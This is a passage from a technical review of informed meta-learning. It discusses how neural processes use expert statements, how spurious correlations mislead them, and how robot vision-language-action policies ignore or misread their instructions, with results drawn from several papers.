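where the sum runs over the five species. The INP interprets a description correctly if it turns it into weights that pick out photographs of that bird. To learn what "orange bill" means, for instance, it has to find out which features of CLIP's vectors go with orange bills.

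Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried three forms of knowledge:

- **Attributes.** A list of 312 numbers gives the share of a species' photographs that show each attribute, such as a certain wing colour or beak shape.
- **Averaged captions.** People had written captions for the individual photographs. CLIP's text encoder turned each caption into a vector, and the vectors for each species were averaged.
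- **Generated descriptions.** GPT-4 read five captions chosen at random for a species and wrote one short description.

The table gives accuracy on five species that were new to the INP, in per cent.

| Labelled photographs per species | No knowledge | Attributes | Averaged captions | Generated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 87.5 | 87.4 | 50.3 |
| 1 | 82.2 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 85.1 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
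| 10 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 89.0 |

Without labelled photographs, the generated descriptions still do much better than guessing (20%), but far worse than attributes or averaged captions. The gap is wider with ten species to choose from, where attributes score 81.1%, averaged captions 78.5% and generated descriptions 33.7%.

The averaged captions are also free text, and they did as well as the attributes with five species, so free text alone may not explain this result. Several other things changed along with the wording.

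One difference is the amount of evidence behind each form of knowledge. The attributes and averaged captions summarise all the photographs of a species, about 59 on average, apparently including those the INP must classify. A generated description draws on five captions. Averaging also handles disagreement better. For one species, some captions describe the bird as black and another describes it as grey. Averaging them gives something in between, while GPT-4's description gave the bird both a "black body" and a "dull grey coat".

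The network also encoded the generated descriptions differently from the averaged captions. CLIP's training matches each picture to a single vector for the whole of its paired text, and the averaged captions use these vectors. For the descriptions, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar averaged all the outputs of the text encoder's last layer, which CLIP's training had not matched to pictures in the same way. They found that they also had to retrain the text encoder to align the descriptions with the photographs. The encoder has tens of millions of adjustable parameters and there were only 100 training species, so it may have overfitted.

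Finally, the INP for generated descriptions started from the weights of a trained uninformed model, while the other two were trained from scratch. With ten species and ten photographs of each, it scored highest, at 84.1% against 82.6% without knowledge. A description should add little when there are that many photographs, so the longer training may explain the lead.

The 37-point gap reflects too many differences to attribute it to any one of them. One could test how much the wording itself matters by having GPT-4 summarise all the captions for each species and encoding the summaries in the same way as the captions.

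### What a pretrained text encoder takes over

The attributes suggest that counting meanings is not enough to measure the complexity of knowledge. They have 312 separate meanings, compared with three in the sine experiment, yet the INP learned to use them from 100 species. One reason is that every species comes with values for all 312 attributes, so learning one doesn't have to wait for examples that include it, as learning b did. Many attributes probably also occur together, which leaves fewer independent meanings to learn. CLIP had already learned to represent what birds look like, so the INP only had to connect the attributes with existing features. The number of tasks a model needs therefore depends on what its pretrained parts already represent as well as on the number of meanings.

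A pretrained text encoder gives similar help with language. A network trained from scratch would have to learn from 507 forecasts that "late morning" and "shortly before noon" are nearly the same time. RoBERTa can give such phrases similar vectors, so the INP doesn't have to learn what each one means separately.

The INP still has to learn from the training days how the forecast text relates to the temperature curve. GPT-4's forecasts use "chilly" for both 0.5 °C and −23.0 °C, so knowing how people normally use the word helps little, and the INP has to learn that the number matters more than the adjective. It must also learn how a low "by dawn" affects the rest of the curve.

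CLIP has already learned to relate words to pictures, which leaves the INP less to learn and makes the result for averaged captions hard to interpret. CLIP might have sorted many of the birds correctly by itself, by comparing the vectors of captions and photographs, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not report how well it would have done. The attributes are better evidence that the INP learned meanings from its training tasks, because they did not pass through CLIP's text encoder. A two-layer network had to learn from the training species how 312 unlabelled numbers relate to photographs.

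Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point to recent work in which a general language model receives both the data points and the expert's text in its prompt and predicts the next values directly. This approach doesn't require collecting training tasks, and the model can add what it already knows about the subject. However, the model may have unwanted biases, and converting the numbers into text may limit accuracy. They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by training a language model further on tasks paired with expert knowledge.

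A language model can also turn the statement into data. *Compile by Training* (2026) starts from a written specification of a function, such as extracting the identifiers of papers from links to PDF files while ignoring links to abstracts. The specification contains too few labelled examples to train on, so one or more language models, called teachers, write pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The system then trains a small adapter for a shared model on these pairs. A cheaper teacher writes most of the examples, and a larger one adds others.

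The teachers interpret the specification, so the model being trained doesn't have to, and it needs no collection of other tasks with their own specifications. The system rejects malformed or incomplete batches of teacher responses, but this only checks the form of the examples. If a teacher misinterpreted a loosely worded specification, it could produce hundreds of well-formed examples of the wrong function.

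## How spurious correlations make a model misread knowledge

A model can learn the wrong thing even from many training tasks and precisely worded statements when two properties, such as slope and oscillation, are correlated in training but not in later tasks.

### The correlation experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with the curves f(x) = ax + sin(bx), which have no height parameter. They drew a and b from a joint normal distribution in which a has mean 0 and variance 1, b has mean 3 and variance 2, and their covariance is s, so their correlation is ρ = s/√2. They trained a new INP and a new NP, the uninformed baseline, for each of six values of s from 0 to 1.4. In every task the INP received either a or b.

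In all the test tasks, a and b were independent. These tasks differed from the training tasks only in how slopes were paired with oscillations. Each parameter on its own had the same distribution in both, so the expert never gave an unusual value, and "b = 5" always described the same property.

The table shows average log-likelihoods on the test tasks with 0, 1 and 15 context points.

| Correlation in training | INP, 0 | NP, 0 | INP, 1 | NP, 1 | INP, 15 | NP, 15 |
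|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −139.1 | −209.2 | −99.0 | −102.1 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 0.21 | −174.4 | −196.5 | −73.1 | −120.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.42 | −266.1 | −221.7 | −95.0 | −108.6 | 3.1 | −2.2 |
| 0.64 | −356.4 | −214.0 | −108.1 | −160.3 | −4.3 | −11.6 |
| 0.85 | −795.6 | −321.8 | −234.4 | −200.0 | −74.1 | −66.2 |
| 0.99 | −1367.3 | −410.7 | −830.9 | −527.3 | −332.2 | −313.0 |

Without context data, the expert's statement improves performance by 70 points when the training parameters are independent. When their correlation is 0.42, the statement worsens performance by 44 points, though that is only about two standard errors. When it is 0.99, the statement worsens performance by 957 points.

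When the spurious correlation is moderate, context data can offset the harm it does. At a correlation of 0.64, the INP trails the NP by 142 points with no context data, but leads by 52 with one data point and still leads with fifteen. At 0.85 and 0.99, the INP trails at every amount of data tested.

The NP also does worse, although it receives no statements. At a correlation of 0.99 it scores −313 with fifteen points, compared with 5.4 when the training parameters were independent. The INP's score is only 19 lower than the NP's at that stage, so most of the remaining drop in score has little to do with the statement.

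Each model was apparently trained only once at each correlation, and the standard errors reflect only the choice of test tasks. Small differences between neighbouring rows may therefore be due to chance, but the collapse at high correlations is far too large for that.

### What the model infers from b

For two correlated normal variables, a standard formula gives the distribution of a once b is known:

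mean of a = (s/2)(b − 3)

variance of a = 1 − s²/2 = 1 − ρ²

With s = 1.4 and b = 5, a learner that has learned the training tasks predicts a slope of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.14, which is correct for those tasks. At test, the slope has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever b is. The most likely test slope, 0, is about ten of the learner's standard deviations from its prediction.

A learner that ignored the correlation would guess a slope of 0 and have an average squared error of 1. For a learner that uses it, the error at test is a − (s/2)(b − 3). Since a and b are now independent, the variances of the two parts add up:

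1 + (s²/4) · 2 = 1 + s²/2 = 1 + ρ²

The squared error therefore doubles at worst. False confidence does far more harm, as the average log loss for the slope shows at s = 1.4:

| Prediction for the slope | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 (correct) | 1.42 |
| Mean from the correlation, standard deviation 1.41 | 1.76 |
| Mean from the correlation, standard deviation 0.14 | 48.46 |

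The wrong mean costs 0.34 if the learner is honest about its uncertainty. Overconfidence costs another 46.7.

In general, using the correlation gains −½ log(1 − ρ²) on tasks like those in training. On tasks without the correlation it loses

ρ²/(1 − ρ²) + ½ log(1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Expected spread of a | Gain in training | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
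| 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.96 | 47.04 |

The gains and losses are the same when the expert reveals a and the learner infers b. The loss stays small up to a correlation of 0.64, then grows very fast because the expected spread shrinks towards zero. The experimental results follow the same shape.

It does not match their size. An exact learner's total score on a task would fall by about as much as its score for the slope, since 100 targets reveal the slope almost completely. At 0.99, it would lose 47 points, not hundreds.

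Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, which averages over 32 sampled curves. Suppose b is 5 and the true slope is 0. If the learner draws 32 slopes around 1.4 with a spread of 0.14, the lowest will typically be about 1.1. A curve with that slope loses about 2,000 points over the 100 targets, if the learner predicts the correct noise. Even a perfect reasoner with the wrong prior could therefore have scored worse than the INP's −1,367.

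### Why a true statement can mislead

There are two ways to interpret "b = 5" that fit the training tasks equally well. It could mean only that the curve oscillates at speed 5, in a world where such curves happen to be steep. Or it could mean that the curve oscillates at speed 5 and is steep. Both interpretations predict the same curves in training and so have the same training loss. More tasks of the same kind would not help to separate them. (A similar ambiguity can teach a robot to ignore its instructions.)

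Bayes' rule shows where the two interpretations differ:

p(f | K) ∝ p(K | f) · p(f)

If an engineer specified the meaning of the knowledge, p(K|f), separately from the mix of functions, p(f), they could replace p(f) when the mix changed and keep p(K|f). The INP learns only p(f|K), which combines the two, so neither can be changed separately.

Image models show a similar effect. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and height, which a model may encode together as "size" because they rise together in the data. In one experiment, they trained models on images of three-dimensional shapes in which larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. They scored how hard it was to separate pairs of properties in the model's internal code. With the strongest correlation, the score was 0.38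 for size and angle, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. Without the correlation, the score for size and angle was 0.08.

Träuble and colleagues also prove that this mixing is optimal for a model whose latent coordinates are independent when the true properties are correlated, because the model can match the data exactly only by mixing the properties. A model that gave each property its own coordinate would also generate combinations that never occur, such as tall people with tiny feet, and so assign too little probability to combinations that do. The proof doesn't cover the INP, but the INP's distribution over z also treats the coordinates as independent, so its training probably favours mixing too.

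Mixing does not always prevent a model from handling new combinations. One of the image models reconstructed large objects at small angles, although it had never seen any in training. But that model received the new image as input, while an INP with no context data receives only the statement and must fill in the slope from what it learned.

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) suggests that telling the model both parameters in every task might not solve the problem. Even when every property in the training data has a label, an ordinary supervised loss does not stop the part of the code for one property from carrying information about another. Forcing the parts to be independent also fails, because the properties are correlated. The paper proposes conditional independence, which allows the parts to be correlated only as far as the properties are, and finds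 that the resulting codes still work when the correlation changes.

### Misunderstanding, or correct inference from unrepresentative tasks?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that the INP overfits to the correlation and so ends up "misunderstanding" (their quotation marks) the knowledge. Arguably, though, the INP made a sound statistical inference. Steep curves did oscillate quickly in every environment it was trained on, and ignoring this would have worsened its results by up to 1.96 points per task. Wakayama and Suzuki's theory supports this view, since the ideal learner they describe also bases its inferences on the mix of tasks it was trained on.

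*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a correlation can be spurious in the usual scientific sense, meaning not causal, and still be stable and useful. For example, tides and the brightness of the night don't affect each other, but both follow the phase of the moon, so one can help predict the other. If the link between slope and oscillation had a similar stable cause, using it would be a sound way for an INP to make predictions.

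Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, offer a more precise way to divide the blame. They study prior-data fitted networks, close relatives of neural processes that learn from artificial datasets to predict as Bayes' rule would. They split such a network's error on real tasks into three parts:

- **Context error**, which even exact Bayesian inference makes, because a few data points leave the function uncertain.
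- **Amortisation error**, the network's distance from exact Bayesian inference on the kind of tasks it trained on.
- **Prior error**, which arises because the real tasks differ from the training tasks.

Hülskamp and colleagues compared their networks with a very thorough Bayesian calculation and found a small amortisation error, which was largest in settings that were rare in training. This supports the "correct inference" view for ordinary tasks, but it is weaker evidence about a curve with b = 5 and a slope of 0, which a training set with a correlation of 0.99 would almost never contain. Their scheme counts any extra error the network makes on such a curve as prior error, along with the error that exact inference would make from the wrong prior.

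The scores with fifteen context points help separate these two errors. Take b = 5 and a true slope of 0 again, and suppose the points are spread evenly between −2 and 2. The learner's prior belief about the slope has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1/0.02 = 50. The data have a precision of about 20/0.04 = 500, where 20 is the sum of the squared inputs and 0.04 the variance of the noise. Exact inference weights the two accordingly:

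expected slope = (50 · 1.4 + 500 · 0) / 550 ≈ 0.13

So the data almost completely correct the wrong prior, and the learner should lose only a few points, even if its score depends on 32 draws. But the INP scored −332, and the NP did nearly as badly. The calculation is harder when the expert reveals a, because b is inside the sine, but fifteen data points should usually correct that case too.

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Without context data, the INP's error is roughly what correct inference from unrepresentative tasks would produce. But no reasonable reading of the training tasks justifies its failure to recover when data contradict the pattern. Probably neither network had learned how to respond to curves outside the pattern. "Misunderstanding the knowledge" is a poor name for this failure, because the NP fails in the same way and was given no knowledge.

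Whether the INP misread "b = 5" depends on what the expert needs. It used the information well enough to make good predictions on tasks like those in training. But an expert who wants to steer the model needs "b = 5" to change the oscillation without changing the slope, and the INP failed to do this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose informed meta-learning mainly as a way for experts to steer models, so their model should be judged on whether it allows such control.

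### Training on tasks that break the correlation

The most direct remedy is to include training tasks in which the correlation does not hold. In theory a few go a long way. Suppose a share α of the training tasks has independent parameters. An exact learner that hears "b = 5" then keeps at least a probability α on the possibility that the slope could be anything. Its loss on a test task, relative to a learner with the right prior, can be at most

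log(1/α)

The limit is 4.6 points when 1% of the tasks are of this kind and 2.3 when 10% are, compared with an average loss of 47 when none are. A network needs more of these tasks than an exact learner does, because 1% of 1,000 tasks gives it only ten examples from which to learn an exception.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many exceptions to a spurious correlation a network needs to see before it learns the intended goal. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes, rewarding it for reaching the cheese. The cheese was nearly always in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned almost the same reward. Under ordinary training, the mouse reliably learned to go to the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had it elsewhere. In another version, the cheese usually lay on a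 dish, and it was enough for about 1% of the mazes to have the cheese off the dish.

They also prove why a small share of exceptions may not be enough. Training stops at a solution that is only approximately the best, so if the exceptions are rarer than the allowed error, a mouse that always goes to the corner is still an acceptable solution.

Their remedy is to select mazes by regret, the gap between the reward the mouse earned and the best reward possible in that maze. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is not in the corner, so those mazes appear more often in training. With this selection, the mouse learned to seek the cheese in the corner task when only 1% of mazes were exceptions. The strongest version, which also edited mazes to make similar ones and used the exact best possible reward, worked even when only one maze in 100,000 was an exception.

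Selection by regret can only amplify exceptions that exist or that the designer can create. It also needs a reliable reward and a good estimate of the best possible result. In a harder game with keys and chests, the method that edited mazes did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own attempts. An informed meta-learner could train more on tasks where its predictions fall furthest short of the best possible ones, but nobody knows the best possible predictions for real tasks.

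#### Learning to ignore correlations in general

A designer who doesn't know which correlations will break would like a model that distrusts them in general. An attempt from 2024, Zheng, Ye and Zhang's *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, used meta-learning for this. A vision-language model wrote captions for the training photographs, and a program collected the nouns and adjectives as possible spurious attributes. Each attribute then received a score for how much a classifier depended on it to recognise a class:

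score = tanh | log( accuracy with the attribute / accuracy without it ) |

If a classifier recognises 90% of landbirds on grass but only 45% of other landbirds, grass scores 0.6 out of 1. Zheng and colleagues built training tasks from high-scoring attributes. In one task, the classifier might learn from landbirds on land and then be tested on landbirds over the ocean, so it fails if it relies on the background.

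The method made classifiers more robust without anyone having to list the correlations in advance. But it depends on captions from a vision-language model, which may omit the attributes that matter in a specialised field. On celebrity photographs, the classifier came to rely more on some attributes it had hardly used before. The method also covers only image classification, where one can rearrange existing photographs. That isn't possible in the same way for a set of curves in which every fast one is steep.

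Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, show that a model trained on one correlation can learn a very narrow lesson. They trained a transformer to tell landbirds from waterbirds using up to 512 labelled examples in its input. The background matched the bird in 90% of these examples, but in only half of the images the model had to classify. The model learned not to rely on the background, and it outperformed established training methods for most of the example counts tested.

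When they then strengthened the background signal without retraining the model, it classified every bird with a matching background correctly and all the rest wrongly. It had apparently learned to suppress one particular signal rather than to check which signals were reliable.

A new model trained on 4 million artificial sequences, in which the classes and the spurious features kept changing, learned a more general skill. It handled unfamiliar species, and also the original landbirds and waterbirds, which it had never trained on. It still failed completely with the strengthened background, though its performance did not drop until the added signal reached about 40% of the average size of the vectors that represent the images.

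This method requires a label for the spurious feature in every training example. Harutyunyan and colleagues had these labels because they planted the features themselves. A designer who simulates curves also has them, and can vary the correlation between a and b from one group of tasks to the next. The bird results suggest that this would protect against correlations of about the strength seen in training, but not against much stronger ones.

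Training several networks and averaging their predictions is easier, but it would probably not help much here. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging independently trained networks consistently improved predictions, but they also showed that it removes only the errors that differ between networks. Networks trained on the same correlated tasks would mostly get the slope wrong in the same way.

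### Telling the model which tasks are relevant

When no exceptions are available for training, someone can still give the model information about the new tasks. Träuble and colleagues did this with labels, using images with known size and angle to fit a linear correction to the two mixed coordinates of a trained image model. With 100 labelled images, the score for size and angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. A linear correction works less well for properties without a natural order, such as colour, or when more than two coordinates are mixed.

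Another option is to give the model example datasets from the new environment, as in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*. With 20 such datasets, that paper's model made predictions on regression problems that were very close to those of a Bayesian model given the correct family of priors. A model could similarly learn from 20 curves with unrelated slopes and oscillations that the old correlation no longer holds, though it would first need training on priors with many different correlations. The researchers did not test this approach with expert statements.

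An expert may know which old tasks resemble the new one without having any data from it. Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, use this kind of knowledge for medical prediction. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes have similar symptoms but different causes, so a model that groups diseases by correlations in the data may transfer the wrong lessons from one to the other. They give each training task a position z that summarises its estimated causes, and let the position shift the prior for the task's model weights w:

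w ~ N(θ + Wz, σ²I)

Here θ is the starting point that all tasks share, and W, learned in training, turns positions into changes in the weights. For a new disease z is unknown, so the method asks an expert whether disease i or disease j is more similar to it. The expert can make mistakes. The model assumes that the probability of answering "i" is

Φ( distance from the new task to j − distance to i )

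where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If j is at distance 2 and i at distance 1, the expert picks i 84% of the time. After a number of such questions, the method can estimate where the new disease belongs.

In simulations, positions based on plain correlations gave the best predictions when the new task resembled the training tasks. As the new task differed more from the training tasks, those predictions got worse, while predictions based on causes stayed accurate. Mäkinen and colleagues prove that the causal prior does no worse than a single shared prior if the combined errors of the expert and the causal analysis are small enough compared with the shift.

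The results on real health records from the UK Biobank were less clear. With one method of estimating causes, expert comparisons improved predictions for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For heart attacks, the same method scored 0.693 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly below a model that used no other diseases, which scored 0.704.

The experts in these experiments were simulated. On the health records, their answers came from applying the model's own causal method to a larger dataset, so it is unknown whether physicians' judgements would work as well. The approach also needs some training tasks with the right causes. If every training curve links slope to oscillation, an expert can say that the new curve resembles none of them, but the model has no better examples to learn from.

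## Why a model can ignore instructions it was trained with

An INP trained on curves with correlated slopes and oscillations infers too much from the expert's statement. Correlated data can also cause a model to ignore the statement. If the rest of the input already determines the right answer in every training task, the model can reach the lowest possible loss without using the statement.

The best evidence that a model can ignore its instructions comes from robots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs the robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on pictures and text, then train it to copy demonstrations in which a person steers the robot. The resulting network is called a policy.

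### When the scene reveals the task

Suppose a developer records demonstrations in two kitchens, each with a cabinet and a bottle. In the white kitchen the instruction is always "open the cabinet", and in the blue kitchen it is always "pick up the bottle". A policy that follows the instruction and a policy that uses only the wall colour would make the same movements in every demonstration, so they would have the same training loss. They would behave differently if someone asked for the bottle in the white kitchen.

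Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe this situation with conditional mutual information, the same quantity as an ideal learner's gain from expert knowledge, with the image in place of the context data. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and an image v,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

Given the image, the instruction can add at most H(ℓ|v) of information about the action, where H(ℓ|v) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. In the two kitchens, the instruction can be determined from the walls, so this limit is zero. Without the images, the same instructions would carry log 2 = 0.69 nats of information about the action.

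If the operator did the other task in 1% of each kitchen's demonstrations, the limit would rise to 0.06. At 10% it would be 0.33, and at 50% the full 0.69.

The INP avoided this problem in the sine experiment because some of its training tasks had no context data, so only the statement could distinguish one curve from another. Robot demonstrations, by contrast, always include camera images.

When this information is zero, a policy that obeys the instruction and one that looks at the walls both reach the lowest loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one the model learns. Lian and colleagues conclude that ordinary training cannot teach a policy to depend on the instruction in this case, which is too strong.

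### How little some robots need their instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a policy without ever showing it the instruction, then tested it on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received instructions. With 50 trials per task, a gap this small could be chance. The result shows that these tasks hardly require an instruction, but not that the policy that received instructions ignored them.

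They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks grouped into four suites. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| LIBERO suite | Instruction hidden | Instruction given |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that always did the same task would score about 10%. In the other suites, the arrangement of the objects largely reveals the task.

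Policies trained with instructions can still fail to use them. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. This is a single illustrated task from the Object suite, and the nonsense text doesn't specify a different task, so continuing the usual one is not clearly a mistake.

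A valid instruction for a different task is a better test of whether a model follows instructions. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) kept the starting scene fixed and swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there. They ran 21,350 episodes with the policy OpenVLA-OFT, including some with garbled instructions. In the Object suite, the policy carried out the swapped instruction at most 1% of the time and did the scene's usual task at least 97% of the time.

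In that test the robot had practised both tasks, though in different scenes. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote new instructions for familiar scenes, some involving objects that had previously been in the background. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%. For π0.5, a newer policy, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%.

Some of these failures could have come from difficulty handling unfamiliar objects, so Fang and colleagues also counted how often the gripper touched the right object. OpenVLA-OFT touched it in only 4.7% of trials and π0.5 in 30.8%. In one set of tasks, removing the object that the robot had handled in training raised the average success rate of three policies from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing them away from the instructed one.

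### Misreading an instruction is different from ignoring it

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave π0.5 the instruction "do not" followed by the name of a task. The robot still did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. The difference is only three trials, but adding "do not" clearly did not stop the robot from doing the task.

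Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that π0.5 does not follow the meaning of instructions, but it does not show that π0.5 ignores the words. A policy that recognised the name of the task but had never learned "do not" would behave the same way, and demonstrations of a robot doing things are unlikely to teach it what "do not" means. The words also mattered in other tests, where an empty instruction reduced π0.5's success from 91.0% to 31.6% in the Object suite and from 92.6% to 5.8% in the Goal suite, with 500 episodes in each condition.

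A policy ignores an instruction if changing the instruction doesn't change its behaviour, and misreads it if its behaviour changes in the wrong way. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) contains a clear case of misreading. Robots had to grasp whichever of two objects the instruction identified, by either position or colour. The researchers rearranged the objects so that familiar words and positions appeared in new combinations. The table shows how often each policy grasped the right object, in per cent.

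| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

A policy that ignored the instruction would choose the same object whichever colour was named, so its scores for "red" and "blue" would add up to 100% if it always grasped something. GR00T-N1.6's scores add up to 10%, so it responded strongly to the colour words but usually chose the wrong object. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the word still triggered that movement when the red object was at the top.

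Being-H0.5, whose colour scores add up to 140%, made some use of the words but often took the upper object regardless. The scores for π0.5 add up to 105%, which looks as if it ignored the words, but it often stopped before grasping anything. The researchers suggest that the learned downward movement and the sight of the red object above cancelled each other out. All the scores are multiples of 5%, so each may come from only about 20 trials, but that is enough to rule out guessing for GR00T-N1.6.

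GR00T-N1.6's mistake resembles that of an INP that predicts a steep curve when told only that the curve oscillates quickly. In both cases, the words were informative in training but came with something else, and the model learned the combination. A model ignores words that were redundant in training. A misread word still gives the person instructing the model some control, though not the control they expect, while an ignored word gives them none.

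A model can also ignore an instruction that it has encoded accurately. Grant and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five VLAs. The classifiers identified the type of prompt (such as normal, negated or empty) from late-layer activations with over 99% accuracy, even when the prompt type had little effect on the movements.

### Where instructions do matter

OpenVLA-OFT ignored swapped instructions in the Object suite but followed them in the Goal suite, where it carried out the swapped instruction 97% of the time in Xie and Alanwar's experiment. It did equally well with paraphrases, but success fell to 74% when only the content words remained. Given gibberish, it performed one default task, such as turning on the stove. A single policy trained on all four suites followed 98% of swapped instructions in the Goal suite and none in the Object suite, so one network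 can learn to use language in one kind of scene and ignore it in another.

The information argument predicts this, but redundant instructions sometimes have more influence. In Xie and Alanwar's 5,400 episodes with π0.5, the model obeyed 28% of swapped instructions in the Object suite, did the usual task 30% of the time, and completed neither task in the remaining 42%. Grant and colleagues tested a smaller policy, SmolVLA, in the Object suite without any instruction, and it failed in all 500 episodes. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 48 of 50 such episodes. Both policies could have learned to recognise the task from the scene, but SmolVLA learned to depend on the redundant instructions.

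Xie and Alanwar tried to make a policy neglect its instructions by adding a redundant cue. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image from the Goal suite, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square revealed the task, so the instruction added no information. After 15,005 training steps, the policy still obeyed 92% of instructions that were swapped for another task's while the square indicated the original task. A control policy trained without squares obeyed 93% of swapped instructions.

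Xie and Alanwar attribute this to pretraining. The pretrained model could already process instructions well enough to fit the demonstrations, so learning the squares could reduce almost no further error. In the Object suite, the layout probably had this advantage, because the pretrained vision encoder already represented it. A model can therefore ignore an instruction that carries zero conditional information, but which cue it uses depends on which is easiest to learn from. The experiment used a light form of fine-tuning, and longer or more extensive training might have taught the policy to use the squares.

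*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) provides further evidence that language affects movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instructions for 10,000 moments sampled from demonstrations in LIBERO's Long suite. They then estimated, layer by layer, how the predicted movement would change if the activations from the original instruction replaced those from the altered one, a technique called activation patching.

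Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions and especially to reversed directions, such as "right" instead of "left". They reacted much less to instructions that named an object not in the scene. Most of these results rely on a fast approximation to patching, which correlated closely with exact patching for GR00T N1.7 (0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For π0.5, exact patching also showed large effects of directional words, but with the opposite sign.

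Lian and colleagues' policy scored 86% on the Long suite without instructions, so the instructions there are mostly redundant. The strong reactions therefore suggest a policy can be sensitive to words it hardly needs. But Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they could not tell a correct response to "right" from an incorrect one. They acknowledge that their results show that language influences the action, not that the policy interprets the language correctly.

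### Rewarding information carried by the instruction

LangForce, the training method that Lian and colleagues propose, adds a reward for actions that depend on the instruction:

log [ π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v) ] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

Here π(a|v,ℓ) is the probability the policy assigns to an action given the image and the instruction, and p(a|v) is the action's probability given the image alone. If a policy always opens the cabinet when told to, it scores log(1/0.5) = 0.69 in a kitchen where both tasks are equally common, but log(1/1) = 0 in the white kitchen, where the image alone makes opening the cabinet certain.

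For a policy that matches the demonstrations, the average reward is the conditional mutual information, so this objective cannot add information missing from the data. It can strengthen the policy's response to instructions only if some scenes allow more than one behaviour.

The training procedure is also only a rough version of the formula. The network has 64 extra tokens that summarise its input for the part that generates movements. In one branch these tokens come before the instruction, so they depend only on the image, while in the other they come after it and depend on both. The added term trains the network to predict the instruction from the image and the image-only tokens, although these tokens have received neither the instruction nor the demonstrated action. Some of the benefit may therefore come from preserving the network's language ability. In one example, the ordinary policy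 answered a mathematics question with gibberish, while the LangForce policy could still solve it.

The method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training data. The extra tokens alone accounted for only 2.3 points of that gain. On the RoboCasa tasks, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. In a test with a real robot and four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. The vegetable test is the most direct evidence of better instruction following, because all the training demonstrations came from the same scene. But this also made the instructions informative in training, so the result doesn't show that the method works when instructions are fully redundant.

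Fang and colleagues compare the policy with and without the instruction at run time instead. They compute

action = a_v + ω · (a_vℓ − a_v)

where a_v is the movement predicted from the image alone, a_vℓ is the movement predicted with the instruction, and ω sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference. Suppose the image alone suggests moving 10 cm to the left, and an instruction to go right reduces this to 6 cm. With ω = 1.5 the robot moves 4 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it moves 2 cm to the right. If the instruction makes no difference, there is nothing to exaggerate.

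When a separately trained image-only policy supplied a_v, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the right object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and the task success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. Large values of ω make the movements less accurate.

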